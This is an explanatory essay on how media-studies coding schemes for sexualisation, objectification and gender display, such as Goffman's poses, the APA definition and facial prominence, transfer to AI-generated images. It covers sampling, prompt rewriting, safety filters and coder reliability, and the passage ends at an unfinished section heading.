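# Coding sexualised and objectifying portrayals in AI-generated images: what media-studies schemes measure and how far they transfer

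## Content analysis and image generators: the background

In content analysis, researchers count defined features in a sample of media, using written rules that different people can apply in the same way. Media scholars have long used it to count revealing clothing, suggestive postures and emphasis on body parts in advertisements, magazine covers and music videos. Text-to-image generators, which turn typed descriptions into pictures, now provide a new kind of material to analyse. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone.

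An image generator given the prompt "a portrait of a woman" might return a woman of about thirty in front of a blurred background. She smiles at the camera with her head slightly tilted, in a top that leaves her shoulders bare. Nobody would call the picture pornographic, but a researcher could still code several of its features. It takes little judgement to record whether she smiles, whether she looks at the lens, whether her shoulders are bare and how much of the frame her face fills. Deciding whether she looks sexualised, meaning that the picture emphasises her sexual appeal or availability, requires more interpretation.

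Bare shoulders in a single portrait reveal little, but they become interesting if most pictures of women show them and hardly any pictures of men do. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind. It tested four generators with prompts that named a man or a woman but no occupation, and the share of pictures with bare shoulders was about 60 percentage points higher for women. When the prompt named an occupation, the generators drew work clothes and the gap vanished. The result of even this simple count therefore depends on the prompt.

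### The steps of a content analysis

A content analysis of pictures starts with a question, which determines the population, the full set of pictures the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about. For magazines, that might be every cover of four titles over ten years, which is a finite and archived set. The researcher then draws a sample from it, either at random or by a rule such as taking every third issue.

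Researchers who study image generators often have to make the images first. In a guide to coding AI-generated images, Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) describe one such study, on the problems that arise when generators illustrate menstruation for an educational brochure. The sample was 600 outputs from 15 generators.

A coding scheme also has a unit of analysis, the thing that receives a code. *Pixels of Prejudice* (Elhosary, 2025), a study of AI-generated news pictures, used the whole image as its unit. Döring and Shevtsova's scheme allows the coder either to pick one focal person or to number everyone in the picture and code each in turn. The choice changes the results. A picture of five men in suits and one woman in a swimsuit can be coded as one image containing a revealing outfit, or as six people, one of whom wears a revealing outfit.

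The codebook lists the variables, their possible values and the rules for deciding between them. For each woman in a picture, the menstruation study recorded four things as yes or no: smiling, long hair, a dress or skirt, and sexualised appearance. The short definition of sexualised appearance is that the woman "appears sexualized", so coders depend on the instructions and example pictures in the full codebook to apply it. Döring and Shevtsova derived their categories from the research questions and earlier literature, then refined them on example material. It is safest to finish refining categories before the main count, because a researcher who keeps adding them while looking at the final sample will tend to add the ones that show a difference.

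Coders then practise until they interpret the rules the same way, and two of them code part of the sample independently. Döring and colleagues report double-coding 60 of 600 images, and Elhosary's coders went over 120 of 1,200, a tenth in both cases. The researcher measures agreement with a coefficient that corrects for matches that occur by chance. If agreement is poor, the researcher rewrites the rule or drops the variable. Once agreement is good enough, the coders finish the sample and the counting can start.

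Counting every generated image can overstate the number of independent observations, as it does in Elhosary's study. Elhosary gave DALL·E 3, an OpenAI generator, 300 prompts on seven news topics and asked for four images each time. Where the prompt left gender open, 624 images showed men and 212 showed women, so men made up 74.6%. But Elhosary also noticed that the four images in a set were nearly identical, and both counts are divisible by four, so the 836 images are closer to 209 separate observations. If each set counts once, Elhosary's chi-square statistic for the imbalance falls from 203 to about 51. That is still far more than chance would produce, so the finding holds, but a smaller imbalance might not have. The 74.6% also partly reflects how the prompts were written, because 230 of the 300 were follow-ups that Elhosary wrote in response to biases in earlier images.

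Even a perfect count describes only the pictures, not who saw them, how often, alongside what, or how viewers reacted. How common a feature is doesn't determine whether it hurts viewers. Döring and colleagues therefore point to interviews, surveys and experiments for studying viewers' perceptions and effects. A researcher who finds bare shoulders in most portraits of women, for example, has found a pattern that might do harm, but testing whether it does requires a separate study of viewers.

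### From prompt to picture

The text a user types, called the prompt, does not fully determine the picture, because the generator also needs a random starting point, which is set by a number called the seed. In a diffusion model, a common type of generator, the seed produces a field of visual noise. The model removes this noise step by step, and the prompt guides each step. The generators that Chakraborty and colleagues tested used 20 to 50 steps. Running the same model with the same prompt, seed and settings reproduces the same picture, but changing the seed produces a different woman, perhaps in a different top.

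This allows an experiment that is impossible with a magazine archive. Chakraborty and colleagues kept the seed, swapped "man" for "woman" and compared the two pictures, so only the gender word could have caused any difference. They could do this because they used models that anyone can download and run. Commercial services give less control. The output options in OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, include size, quality and file format, but not a seed.

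A generator learns associations from the enormous numbers of captioned images that developers train it on. Many captions come from the web and describe their images poorly. For DALL·E 3, Ramesh and co-authors at OpenAI built a separate program to write fuller captions for the training images, and the resulting generators followed prompts more closely. The generator still has to fill in any details missing from the prompt. If the training pictures of women often show bare shoulders and the captions seldom describe them, the generator will plausibly add bare shoulders when the prompt contains the word "woman". Such added details make up much of the default output, which is what a generator returns when the prompt contains no sexual request and leaves dress, pose and framing open.

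Two more layers sit between the user and the picture, and both complicate a count.

Many services use prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the user's text before the image model receives it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives an example in which a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline became a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and snow on Mount Rainier. Users of DALL·E 3 on Microsoft's service could not switch this off, and the same request could produce a different rewrite each time. These additions matter more in pictures of people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety report on the generator, describes an early trial in which the people pictured were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned the rewriter to specify more diverse people. A count of skin tones in the finished images therefore partly reflects words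 the rewriter added. OpenAI still rewrites prompts automatically but returns the revised text to developers with the image, so a researcher can save it and check whether a feature came from the rewriter or the image model.

The other layer is the safety filter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before generation and on the finished image before the user sees it. A researcher can only code what gets through. Refusals leave gaps in the sample, and Döring and Shevtsova sensibly give wrongly refused prompts their own code. Filters can also change images without refusing the prompt. OpenAI found that an early DALL·E 3 sometimes returned suggestive images for innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park, and that the problem was most pronounced for women. Whenever a classifier flagged an image, OpenAI ran the prompt again and steered the generation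 away from whatever had triggered the flag. This reduced the rate of such images to 0.7% on a test set of prompts chosen to provoke them. A content analysis of the released product measures the generator and this correction together and cannot separate them.

The four leading families of image generators in late 2026 are OpenAI's GPT Image models, which ChatGPT users know as Images; Google's Nano Banana models, part of its Gemini line; Midjourney; and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs. *13 Best AI Image Generators of 2026* (Serebrennikova) and *The 9 Best AI Image Generators in 2026 (Compared and Ranked)* (Dupple, 2026) both include all four, though the versions they list are already out of date.

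Image generators change quickly. OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025 (OpenAI, *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, 2025), then Images 2.0 in April 2026, 2.5 in September and 2.6 in November. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in both a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons before producing the final image. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 from its service in March 2026, so nobody can repeat Elhosary's study there, whereas researchers can recode the same back issue of a magazine.

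### Who appears, and how

Researchers look for two kinds of bias in AI-generated pictures. Representational bias is the over- or under-representation of a group, and presentational bias is a systematic difference in how groups are portrayed. A developer could correct the first without changing the second. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a study of workplace pictures from the image generators DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, reports an example of each. The representational bias was in the numbers, as 410 of the 602 pictures showed men and 192 showed women. The presentational bias was in facial expression, as 72.9% of the women smiled, compared with 29.5% of the men.

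Representational bias is easier to measure at scale, because a program can sort people by apparent gender and count them. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 2.3 million images from five models, and found women mostly in scenes of care and men in technical or physical work. Most earlier research also focuses on representational bias. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies. Of these, 32 dealt with gender, including 23 that dealt with occupations, and the survey lists only two under explicit content.

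Sexualisation is mainly a matter of how a person is presented. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that when a user asks for a woman and gets one, counting the women and men in the images reveals nothing. Researchers can still examine her posture, clothes and gaze and the framing of the image, using coding schemes that already exist in media research.

### The problem of transfer

Researchers built those schemes for published photographs of real people. A photographer directed a model, an editor chose one frame of many, and the picture ran beside a headline or a product. Each of these facts helps a coder or reader interpret the picture. For example, a swimsuit has a different meaning in an advertisement for car tyres than in one for swimsuits, and the choice of frame is evidence of what the editor wanted to show.

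In an AI-generated portrait of a woman, nobody posed, no headline or product surrounds her, and nobody picked the image over other frames. Elhosary distinguishes generated images from journalistic ones by intent: journalists bring their own views to a picture, while an image model has none and reproduces the biases in its data. That is mostly right, but people at the company also make editorial decisions, such as when OpenAI tunes its prompt rewriting or decides how suggestive an image may be. They set these decisions as standing rules for billions of pictures, without reviewing each one.

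Defining the population to sample is harder, because a generator has no fixed set of images, only those it would make for whatever people might type. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a default tendency to show people who look female, while Elhosary's news prompts to the same generator produced three men for every woman. Both results can be correct, because the proportion of women depends on the prompts. Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by collecting AI-generated images that people have already posted or published, but these show what users chose to share rather than what the generator produces by default.

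Whether an old scheme still works on the new pictures comes down to three tests.

1. Validity: does the code measure the concept it is named after? Bare shoulders are easy to record, but a woman in an evening gown and a woman in a bath towel both have them, and a count of shoulders is a count of sexualisation only if the two reliably go together.
2. Reliability: do independent coders give the same picture the same code? They may agree about shoulders almost every time and still disagree about whether the portrait "appears sexualized".
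3. Comparability: does a score mean the same thing for every group, generator and medium in the comparison? A bare chest on a man and on a woman may need different codes or different readings. Generators differ too. When Chakraborty and colleagues ranked 20 occupations by how differently each generator depicted men and women, the rankings from different generators correlated at only 0.04 to 0.45, so a result from one is a poor guide to the next.

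## Sexualisation, objectification and gender display: three different concepts

Researchers must define a concept before they can check whether a code measures it. Studies of revealing clothes and submissive postures draw on the concepts of sexualisation, objectification and gender display, which researchers often conflate. In *Equal Opportunity Objectification?*, a study of four decades of *Rolling Stone* covers, Hatton and Trautner (2011) found it "somewhat perplexing" that so many studies of sexualisation start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on advertisements, since Goffman had deliberately left sexualisation out. Their own title refers to objectification, but their subtitle and measurements concern sexualisation.

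### Sexualisation

A much-cited definition comes from the American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on the Sexualization of Girls* (2007). The task force contrasted sexualisation with healthy sexuality, which involves mutual respect between consenting partners. It named four conditions, any one of which indicates sexualisation:

1. People value someone only for sexual appeal or behaviour and disregard everything else about them.
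2. People hold someone to a standard that equates physical attractiveness, narrowly defined, with being sexy.
3. People make someone into a thing for others' sexual use, instead of seeing a person who can act and decide independently.
4. Someone inappropriately imposes sexuality on another person.

The task force wrote about girls, but its definition applies to anyone. It placed sexualisation on a continuum, from looking at someone in a sexual way near one end to exploitation and abuse at the other.

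Sexual content alone does not meet the task force's definition of sexualisation. The task force considered suggestive or explicit material only where it met that definition, and it did not count sexual exploration that people choose for themselves. A picture of two adults embracing in bed can therefore be sexual without sexualising either of them.

A coder can see only part of this in a still image. For the first condition, the coder can check whether the picture shows anything about the person besides sexual appeal, such as a task, a tool or a readable emotion. This is only partial evidence, because any portrait leaves out most of what matters about its subject. The second condition concerns a standard, which a coder can see only across a set of images, for instance if the women are all slim, young and wearing makeup whatever the prompt. The third condition leaves visible traces in pose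 and framing, but the coder has to infer the rest.

The fourth condition depends on who chose what, which a viewer can't see in the image. The same photograph could show a woman who planned every detail of the shoot or one whom the photographer pressured.

### Objectification

The third condition draws on the older concept of objectification. *Sexual Objects, Sexual Subjects and Certified Freaks* traces concern with objectification to the feminist activism of the 1970s, first in film studies and radical feminism and then in research on mass communication. In 1995 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defined objectification as treating a human being as an object, and listed seven ways of doing so. Another philosopher, Rae Langton, added three more in 2009. Rea (2019) sets out both lists in *Representational and Attitudinal Sexual Objectification*. In the table, the first seven features are Nussbaum's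 and the last three are Langton's. The judgements about still images in the right-hand column are not theirs.

| Feature | The objectifier treats the person as | What a still image can show |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | a tool for the objectifier's purposes | The use itself, if it is in the frame, such as a woman's back serving as a table |
| Denial of autonomy | lacking self-determination | Restraint, but not whether the person agreed to it |
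| Inertness | lacking agency | A person doing nothing while others act; in a solo portrait this means little |
| Fungibility | interchangeable with other objects | Nothing in a picture of one person; a row of matching figures or a set of pictures can suggest it |
| Violability | lacking boundaries that others must respect | Injury or intrusion, if it is in the frame |
| Ownership | something that others can own, buy or sell | Only symbols, such as a price tag |
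| Denial of subjectivity | someone whose feelings need not count | Nothing directly; a hidden face is weak evidence |
| Reduction to body | identical with a body or body parts | Cropping and emphasis |
| Reduction to appearance | mattering mainly for their looks | Little, since every picture shows mainly looks |
| Silencing | unable to speak | Little, since every still picture is silent |

Stock observes in *Presence of Mind* that people outside universities mostly hear about objectification in complaints about fashion spreads and advertisements, and asks how photographs can objectify anyone. Rea explains that even cropping, which looks like the easiest case, is hard to account for, because no picture can include every attribute of its subject, and leaving one out is different from denying it. A photograph of a torso doesn't depict a headless person, since it would have to show the empty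 space above the neck to do that.

Rea discusses a repair proposed by Kathleen Stock, in which objectifying images play down or ignore the signs that a person has a mind. A coder could apply this idea because gaze, expression and purposeful activity are visible. Rea objects that some pornography caters to people aroused by a psychological type, such as the cold or the needy, and can objectify someone while drawing attention to their mind. Rea instead proposes that a representation objectifies someone if it discourages the appropriate degree of empathy with that person's interests and desires. This handles the unusual cases better, but a coder can't see discouraged empathy in a picture, so a researcher would have to measure it in an audience.

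Philosophers also disagree about how much "objectification" should cover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, Nussbaum thought that some objectification is harmless. Using a lover's stomach as a pillow treats him as a tool, but it is not wrong if he consents and the relationship is otherwise respectful. Lina Papadaki replied that this makes the concept too broad, because a passenger also uses a taxi driver to get somewhere. A codebook would have the same problem if it told coders to mark an image "objectified" whenever one of the ten features seemed present. Coders would flag almost every stock photograph, since the model in it is there to serve someone's purpose.

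By contrast, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the philosopher Sally Haslanger reserve "objectification" for something morally objectionable. Stock argues in *Sexual objectification* that their account and Nussbaum's have different aims and so don't seriously disagree. A content analyst therefore doesn't have to decide which account is right, but does need to say which sense they mean, because coding a picture as objectifying in MacKinnon's sense is a moral accusation.

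Nancy Bauer, another philosopher, doubts that any list of criteria can work. Bauer argues that people who share a feminist understanding of the world recognise objectification when they see it, and that criteria won't reveal it to people who don't. This is a serious problem for a codebook, which is a list of criteria. Two coders who share an outlook might agree on every image and still have measured only that outlook. The objection is much weaker against codes for visible details such as bare shoulders.

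Content analysts have mostly used simpler definitions. Hatton and Trautner describe one study that coded a woman as objectified if her main function was to be looked at, and another that required a partly concealed face and some exposure of the body. A smiling fashion model in full view of the camera would count as objectified under the first definition but not the second.

### Objectification theory

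In 1997 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts proposed objectification theory, which describes what happens to women in a culture where people constantly look at and judge their bodies. Women learn to see themselves as an observer would and monitor their own appearance, which the theory links to shame and anxiety, and through these to depression and eating disorders. The theory doesn't define what makes a picture objectifying. Roberts later sat on the American Psychological Association's task force, which cites the theory for the idea that girls may come to treat themselves as sexual objects.

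The philosopher Sandra Bartky had described something similar in 1990. In her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a woman can be both objectifier and objectified, because she can regard herself as a man looking at her would.

A still image cannot show self-objectification, because it is a habit of mind. A picture may show a woman studying herself in a mirror, but not whether she has that habit, and a generated woman has no mind. Fredrickson and Roberts's theory is about the people who look at pictures. A study that cites it and counts cropped bodies measures one supposed cause of self-objectification and none of its effects.

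### Gender display

In *Gender Advertisements*, Goffman (1976) defined gender as the "culturally established correlates of sex" and gender display as the conventional portrayal of those correlates. A display is behaviour or appearance from which onlookers can quickly see who someone is and how they stand towards the people around them. Goffman found many such displays in advertisements, including women with lowered heads beside men who looked straight ahead. He argued that much of this imagery comes from the relation between parent and child, with the man as protector and the woman as needing protection.

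Goffman thought that men and women share an ability to learn and read conventional depictions of masculinity and femininity, and that there may be nothing behind the depictions. He didn't think these displays reveal anything natural about the sexes. The concept of gender display therefore suits the analysis of pictures unusually well, because a pose such as a lowered head is itself the display, while a detail such as a bare shoulder is at best a clue that a picture is sexualised.

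The coder still has to establish that a posture is conventional for one sex. Goffman suggested imagining the picture with the sexes switched and checking whether it looks strange. A researcher using an image generator can make the switch, as Chakraborty and colleagues did.

Gender display and sexualisation often appear together, but either can occur alone. A woman in a buttoned-up coat who leans on a man and gazes up at him displays gender without any sexual cue.

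### Four hard cases

A count of exposed skin would rank a competitive swimmer near the top. But if the picture shows her racing, none of the task force's four conditions clearly applies. The picture presents her as an athlete, her sport requires the swimsuit, and she is not inert. If she lay on a sofa in the same swimsuit, the sport would no longer explain her clothing, though the amount of exposed skin would be the same. A coding scheme therefore needs a code for whether clothing fits the activity. With generated images, coders can also check whether it fits the prompt. A swimsuit is more informative when the prompt was "an accountant" than when it was "a swimmer".

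Hatton and Trautner discuss a *Rolling Stone* cover on which the members of Blind Melon kneel naked with slumped backs, closed mouths and sombre expressions. They compare it with a cover of the model Laetitia Casta, who also kneels naked, but on a bed of rose petals with an arched back and parted lips. On their 23-point scale, the band's cover scored 9 and Casta's 15. The comparison shows that nudity and sexual invitation are separate. Part of the sexual meaning of the band's cover comes from its text, which calls them "ripe and ready", and readers know them as musicians, not just as bodies on display. A coder looking at a generated picture of unknown naked men, with no caption, would have only posture and expression to judge by.

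**A clothed woman cropped to her torso** shows no skin, and if she is modelling a shirt for an online shop, the picture need not be sexual. Yet several of the philosophers' features seem to fit: she is there to display the shirt, any woman of the same size would do, and the picture contains only part of her body. This looks like fairly harmless objectification without sexualisation. The crop becomes more significant if the shop crops out women's heads but not men's. As with fungibility, coders would look for that pattern by comparing sets of pictures.

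The highest-scoring cover in Hatton and Trautner's sample, from 2002, shows Christina Aguilera almost naked on a bed, looking into the camera, with a guitar that she isn't playing. According to Hatton and Trautner, the scholars Rosalind Gill and Susan Bordo resist calling such images sexual objectification because the women in them often appear active, confident or full of desire. If objectification means denying autonomy, a picture of a woman pursuing what she wants doesn't seem to fit the definition.

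Hatton and Trautner reply that the cues accumulate. They argue that nudity alone leaves a picture open to several readings, but nudity combined with a bed, a suggestive pose, provocative touching and a sexual headline leaves viewers little room to see anything except an object for a heterosexual male audience. Gill had also complained that sweeping claims about sexualisation hide the differences between images. Hatton and Trautner answer that the problem is how little the images differ. In the 2000s, 61% of the women on the covers fell into their most sexualised category and only 17% were not sexualised.

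Hatton and Trautner's reply is convincing about the task force's first condition, because a picture crowded with sexual cues does make it hard to see its subject as a musician. It is less convincing about autonomy, because the cues show that the picture is about sex, but not that the woman in it has no will of her own. Their scale only adds points for sexual cues, so a confident gaze or an obvious sense of purpose could never lower a score. They also claim that viewers have little room to interpret the picture differently, but they did not test any viewers.

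In an example from Bordo, women in advertisements with their trousers around their ankles look stripped and exposed, while men in the same state keep their swagger. If Bordo is right, adding up identical cues can also give a picture of a woman and a picture of a man the same score even though their meanings differ.

People can also argue about what a real singer chose, what her record company wanted and who profited. A generated singer has no contract or career to investigate, which leaves only the confidence visible in the picture. A codebook can record that confidence separately from the sexual cues.

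### Can a picture objectify someone who does not exist?

A more radical objection is that the word has no application to default outputs. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To objectify is to treat a person as a thing.
2. A picture can objectify a person only by depicting that person.
3. A default output depicts no actual person.
4. Therefore a default output objectifies nobody.

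The first premise follows Nussbaum's definition. The philosopher Raja Halwani would make it stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he limits objectification to treatment of or behaviour towards someone, because what matters is its impact on the victim, which is impossible if no person is involved.

The third premise is largely right, and Goffman's distinction between subject and model helps to explain why. The subject is the figure that viewers see, such as a nurse, and the model is the real person who posed, perhaps an actress. A photographer needs a model, but a painter can invent a subject. A generated portrait may look like a photograph, but it has a subject and no model, like a painting of an invented person. Images prompted with a real person's name and edits of real photographs are exceptions, but they are not default outputs.

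The argument does rule out one set of complaints, because no model felt exposed or went unpaid, and nobody's consent was missing. Critics have three replies, not all of which dispute the argument.

**Pictures present kinds of people.** This reply rejects the second premise. Goffman mentions an advertisement in which models dressed as nuns gathered around a General Motors station wagon. It raised questions about desecration, although the models were fully covered and weren't used to wearing habits. Any offence was to nuns. Similarly, someone who types "a portrait of a woman" names only a kind of person, and the output shows an example of that kind.

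Jütten (2016) argues in *Sexual Objectification* that Nussbaum's focus on using people fails to explain the social stereotyping that makes such use possible. Jütten instead holds that sexual objectification imposes a social meaning on women that marks them as there to be used. On this view, it can injure women in general, and pictures can contribute to the injury without depicting any particular woman. One picture would contribute almost nothing, but a consistent pattern across millions might contribute a good deal.

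Fiction offers weaker support. Rea develops an account of objectification from fictional figures, including the faery woman in John Keats's poem "La Belle Dame sans Merci", whose point of view the poem omits. A sceptic can answer that the knight objectifies her only within the poem, so it does not follow that any real person is objectified.

The reply that viewers learn from pictures is compatible with the conclusion, because the victims it describes are real women whom viewers later treat differently. The American Psychological Association's task force relies on cultivation theory, which holds that people exposed to consistent themes over time come to see the world in line with those themes. This mechanism doesn't require the people in the pictures to exist. In 1993, MacKinnon described pornography as sex between "real men and unreal women". Langton proposed that when men sexually use pornographic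 artefacts as women, this tends to cause them to use real women as objects.

The evidence for this kind of learning is weaker than the theory. The task force acknowledges that, for convenience, researchers usually test cultivation theory by correlating current viewing with current attitudes, and assume that the result reflects a lifetime of exposure. Such a correlation could also arise because people seek out pictures that match their existing views. The philosopher Andrew Altman similarly argues that men who enjoy scenes of subordination in pornography already found subordination arousing. Deborah Cameron and Elizabeth Frazer object that the causal account treats men as unable to critically interpret what they see.

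These disputes are mostly about pornography, and default outputs are much milder, but the disputes are still relevant. The philosopher Leslie Green argues that television, music videos and fashion also reinforce the idea of women as objects, and everyday generated images are closer to those than to pornography.

The use of real women's photographs to teach generators what a woman looks like does not refute the third premise, because it does not make the output a depiction of all those women, even slightly. Goffman notes that a painter may use a living person as a guide when painting a historical figure, and the painting is still of the historical figure. Training photographs are guides of the same kind, though there are far more of them.

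The photographed women may have a different complaint, that developers used their pictures as raw material without asking. This fits Nussbaum's concept of instrumentality rather well. It would fit equally well if the generated images contained no sexual cues, so counts of those cues are not evidence for or against it.

### Which definitions survive

The concept of gender display applies to generated images almost unchanged. Goffman studied advertisements with make-believe subjects, and he was concerned with those subjects rather than the models who posed for them. Unlike a generated image, a photograph of a woman with a lowered head also proves that a woman once lowered her head. Goffman didn't need that proof, because he never claimed that his advertisements represented how men and women really behave.

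Sexualisation can still describe pictures if the task force's conditions are reworded somewhat. Under the first condition, coders would ask whether a single image gives the figure anything besides sexual appeal. The second condition applies to sets of images. The third can guide the choice of visible cues, but coders cannot observe the sexual use it refers to.

The fourth can't apply as written, because nobody can impose sexuality on a figure who has no choices to override. Its nearest equivalent is sexual emphasis the prompt didn't request. Researchers can check for this more easily than magazine researchers could, if they save both the original prompt and any rewritten version.

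Objectification in Nussbaum's and Halwani's senses requires a real person, so the term cannot label a default output. Coders can record traces that often accompany objectifying treatment, preferably under plain names such as "head outside the frame" or "inactive while others act". Jütten's version can still apply as a claim about large numbers of images and the society that looks at them, but a count can supply evidence only about the images. Applying Rea's version requires measuring viewers' empathy. Fredrickson and Roberts's theory does not depend on whether the woman in the picture exists, since its predictions concern the women looking at her.

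## Coding posture, gaze and facial prominence

Most researchers who code gender display start from the conventional poses in Goffman's *Gender Advertisements*, which sorts several hundred pictures, mostly advertisements, into six categories.

Goffman collected pictures "un-randomly" to illustrate patterns he had noticed. He kept almost every exception he came across and printed them at the end of each series with a special border. This can reasonably show that a convention exists, but not how often advertisers follow it. Later researchers had to turn his observations into rules before they could count how often the patterns appeared.

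### Goffman's six categories

| Category | What the coder looks for | Does it work for one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | The man is taller or larger than the woman | No |
| Feminine touch | Fingers trace, cradle or barely touch an object instead of gripping it, or touch the person's own face or body | Yes |
| Function ranking | The man directs or does the task while the woman assists, watches or takes instruction | No |
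| The family | Mother pairs with daughter and father with son, or the father stands slightly apart | No |
| Ritualisation of subordination | The person lies on a bed or floor, bends a knee, tilts the head or body, smiles broadly or clowns | Mostly, but play-fights and an arm around the shoulder need a partner |
| Licensed withdrawal | The person covers the mouth or face, puts a finger to the lips, lowers the head or looks away | Mostly, but drifting off while leaning on a man needs the man |

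Goffman links many of these poses to subordination by asking how ready the person is to act. A woman lying on the floor can't easily defend herself, and a bent knee would delay her if she had to fight or run. If she covers her eyes or gazes into the distance, she isn't watching what happens around her. He argues that such poses presuppose the goodwill of anyone nearby who could do harm. He reads smiles as appeasement, which inferiors offer more often than superiors do. In feminine touch, the fingers barely touch an object and don't use it, while touching oneself suggests that one's body is "delicate and precious".

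Goffman's categories of relative size, function ranking and the family all compare people, so coders can't use them on an image of one person, such as "a portrait of a woman". The other categories still apply because, as Goffman noticed, even a solitary figure behaves as if someone were standing near the camera. When she tilts her head, she lowers it relative to the viewer. He also found women in "feminine" poses beside other women, and concluded that such pictures contain two roles, which two people of the same sex can fill. Coders should therefore apply the pose codes to men as well.

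Researchers can recover the lost categories by prompting for two people. Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang did this, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, and found that generators gave the man the higher-power role. Relative size needs more care, because most men are taller than most women anyway. Goffman claimed that posing turns this tendency into a near certainty. To test this, researchers would have to compare the height gaps in the images with those between real men and women. In the exceptions, where a woman in Goffman's advertisements was taller than a man, he was almost always her social inferior, often in a servant's costume.

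### Kang's and Lindner's additions

*The portrayal of women's images in magazine advertisements* (Kang, 1997) added two categories, body display and independence. Body display covers revealing clothes, very few clothes or none. For independence, coders judge whether the woman looks self-reliant and assertive overall.

Body display adds exposed skin to a scheme that was otherwise about posture and position. It is easier to code than independence, which doesn't correspond to any single gesture. The two categories can conflict. *“Gender Advertisements” in the Korean Context*, a blog post on how researchers have adapted Goffman's scheme, describes a study of Korean advertising which argued that many scantily dressed women give an impression of "independence and confidence". If a researcher counts bare skin as stereotyping and confidence as its opposite, such a woman could receive a neutral score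 that hides both features.

In 2004 Katharina Lindner added movement, location and objectification. Movement is whether something restricts the woman, such as a blanket wrapped around her. Location is whether she is at home or in a purely decorative setting, rather than somewhere like a workplace. Objectification applies if her main function in the picture is to be looked at.

The codes for movement, location and objectification fit generated portraits poorly. A portrait cropped at the chest can't show whether the woman could walk freely. A blurred background hides the location, but generators blur the background behind men too. Everyone in a portrait is there mainly to be looked at, so Lindner's objectification code would apply to almost every image. That code might still be useful for prompts that name an activity, where a woman who only faces the camera would stand out.

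### The categories applied to 500 selfies

Like generated portraits, selfies usually show one person against an uninformative background. Döring, Reif and Poeschl (2016), in *How gender-stereotypical are selfies?*, collected 250 public Instagram pictures of women and 250 of men with hashtags such as #selfie and #me. They dropped relative size and function ranking because most pictures showed only one person. They kept feminine touch and body display, split ritualisation of subordination into posture and imbalance, and split licensed withdrawal into withdrawing gaze and loss of control. They added codes for habits specific to social media, including the kissing pout and showing off muscles.

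For each code, Döring and colleagues report how many of the selfies that received it showed women. For feminine touch the figure is 84.8%, which is easy to misread as saying that 84.8% of women touched themselves or an object in this way. Because the sample contained 250 selfies of each sex, their figures can be converted into rates:

| Code | Women's selfies | Men's selfies |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance, such as a tilted head or crossed legs | 31.2% | 5.2% |
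| Feminine touch | 26.8% | 4.8% |
| Sparse clothing | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Lying down | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Eyes closed or not on the camera | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| Loss of control, such as loud laughter or a covered mouth | 12.4% | 3.2% |
| Kissing pout | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Showing off muscles | 0% | 6.0% |

Each cue is absent from most women's selfies. The gap between women and men is largest for balance (26 percentage points) and touch (22 points), and only about 5 points for sparse clothing. A researcher who coded only clothes would have concluded that women and men present themselves quite similarly.

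The conversion also weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Döring and colleagues compared the selfies with 288 people in mobile-phone advertisements from German magazines, and concluded that the selfies were more stereotypical on four of six measures. On one of these, imbalance, women made up 85.7% of the unbalanced people in selfies and 58.6% in advertisements. But unbalanced poses were far more common in the advertisements, where roughly 70% of the women and 35% of the men had them. The ratio of women's rate to men's is larger in the selfies (six to one against two to one), but the difference between the rates is larger in the advertisements (35 percentage points against 26), so neither medium is clearly more stereotypical on this measure. Anyone comparing generated images with magazines will face the same problem, and should report the rate for each group.

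Gaze seems to be easier to code in selfies than in advertisements. The coders' agreement on withdrawing gaze, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 1.00 for selfies and 0.44 for advertisements. The selfie figure is weak evidence because it comes from only 20 pictures. But the difference makes sense, because a person taking a selfie either looks at the lens or doesn't, whereas in an advertisement the coder may have to decide whether someone has mentally left the scene. Generated portraits are closer to selfies in this respect.

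### Measuring facial prominence

In 1983 Dane Archer and colleagues proposed a measure of facial prominence that requires almost no interpretation. It is the height of the head, from crown to chin, divided by the height of the visible part of the person. They found that this ratio tended to be larger for men, and called the pattern face-ism.

Suppose a woman's head is 23 cm high. A headshot that ends just below her collarbones shows about 35 cm of her, so her facial prominence is 23/35, or 0.66. A half-length picture that ends at her waist shows about 70 cm, which gives 23/70, or 0.33. If she is 165 cm tall and her whole body is visible, her facial prominence is 23/165, or 0.14. A coder can measure in pixels, because only the ratio matters.

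Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) report in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* that the size of the face affects how viewers judge a person's competence and other traits. They add that researchers associate low facial prominence with more attention to the body and less to the mind. The facial prominence index does not record clothing or pose, so a half-length picture of a woman in a suit and one of her in a bikini both score 0.33.

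Facial prominence also affects the other codes. A picture cropped at the neck can't show a bent knee, crossed legs or a hand on the hip. If a generator shows more of women's bodies than of men's, coders will have more chances to find such poses in women, even if the generator would pose everyone alike. The codebook therefore needs a "not visible" value, separate from "absent". Chakraborty and colleagues discarded torso angle as a measure of whether people were leaning over their work, because the hips were outside the frame in a third of the images.

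### Three generators at two dates

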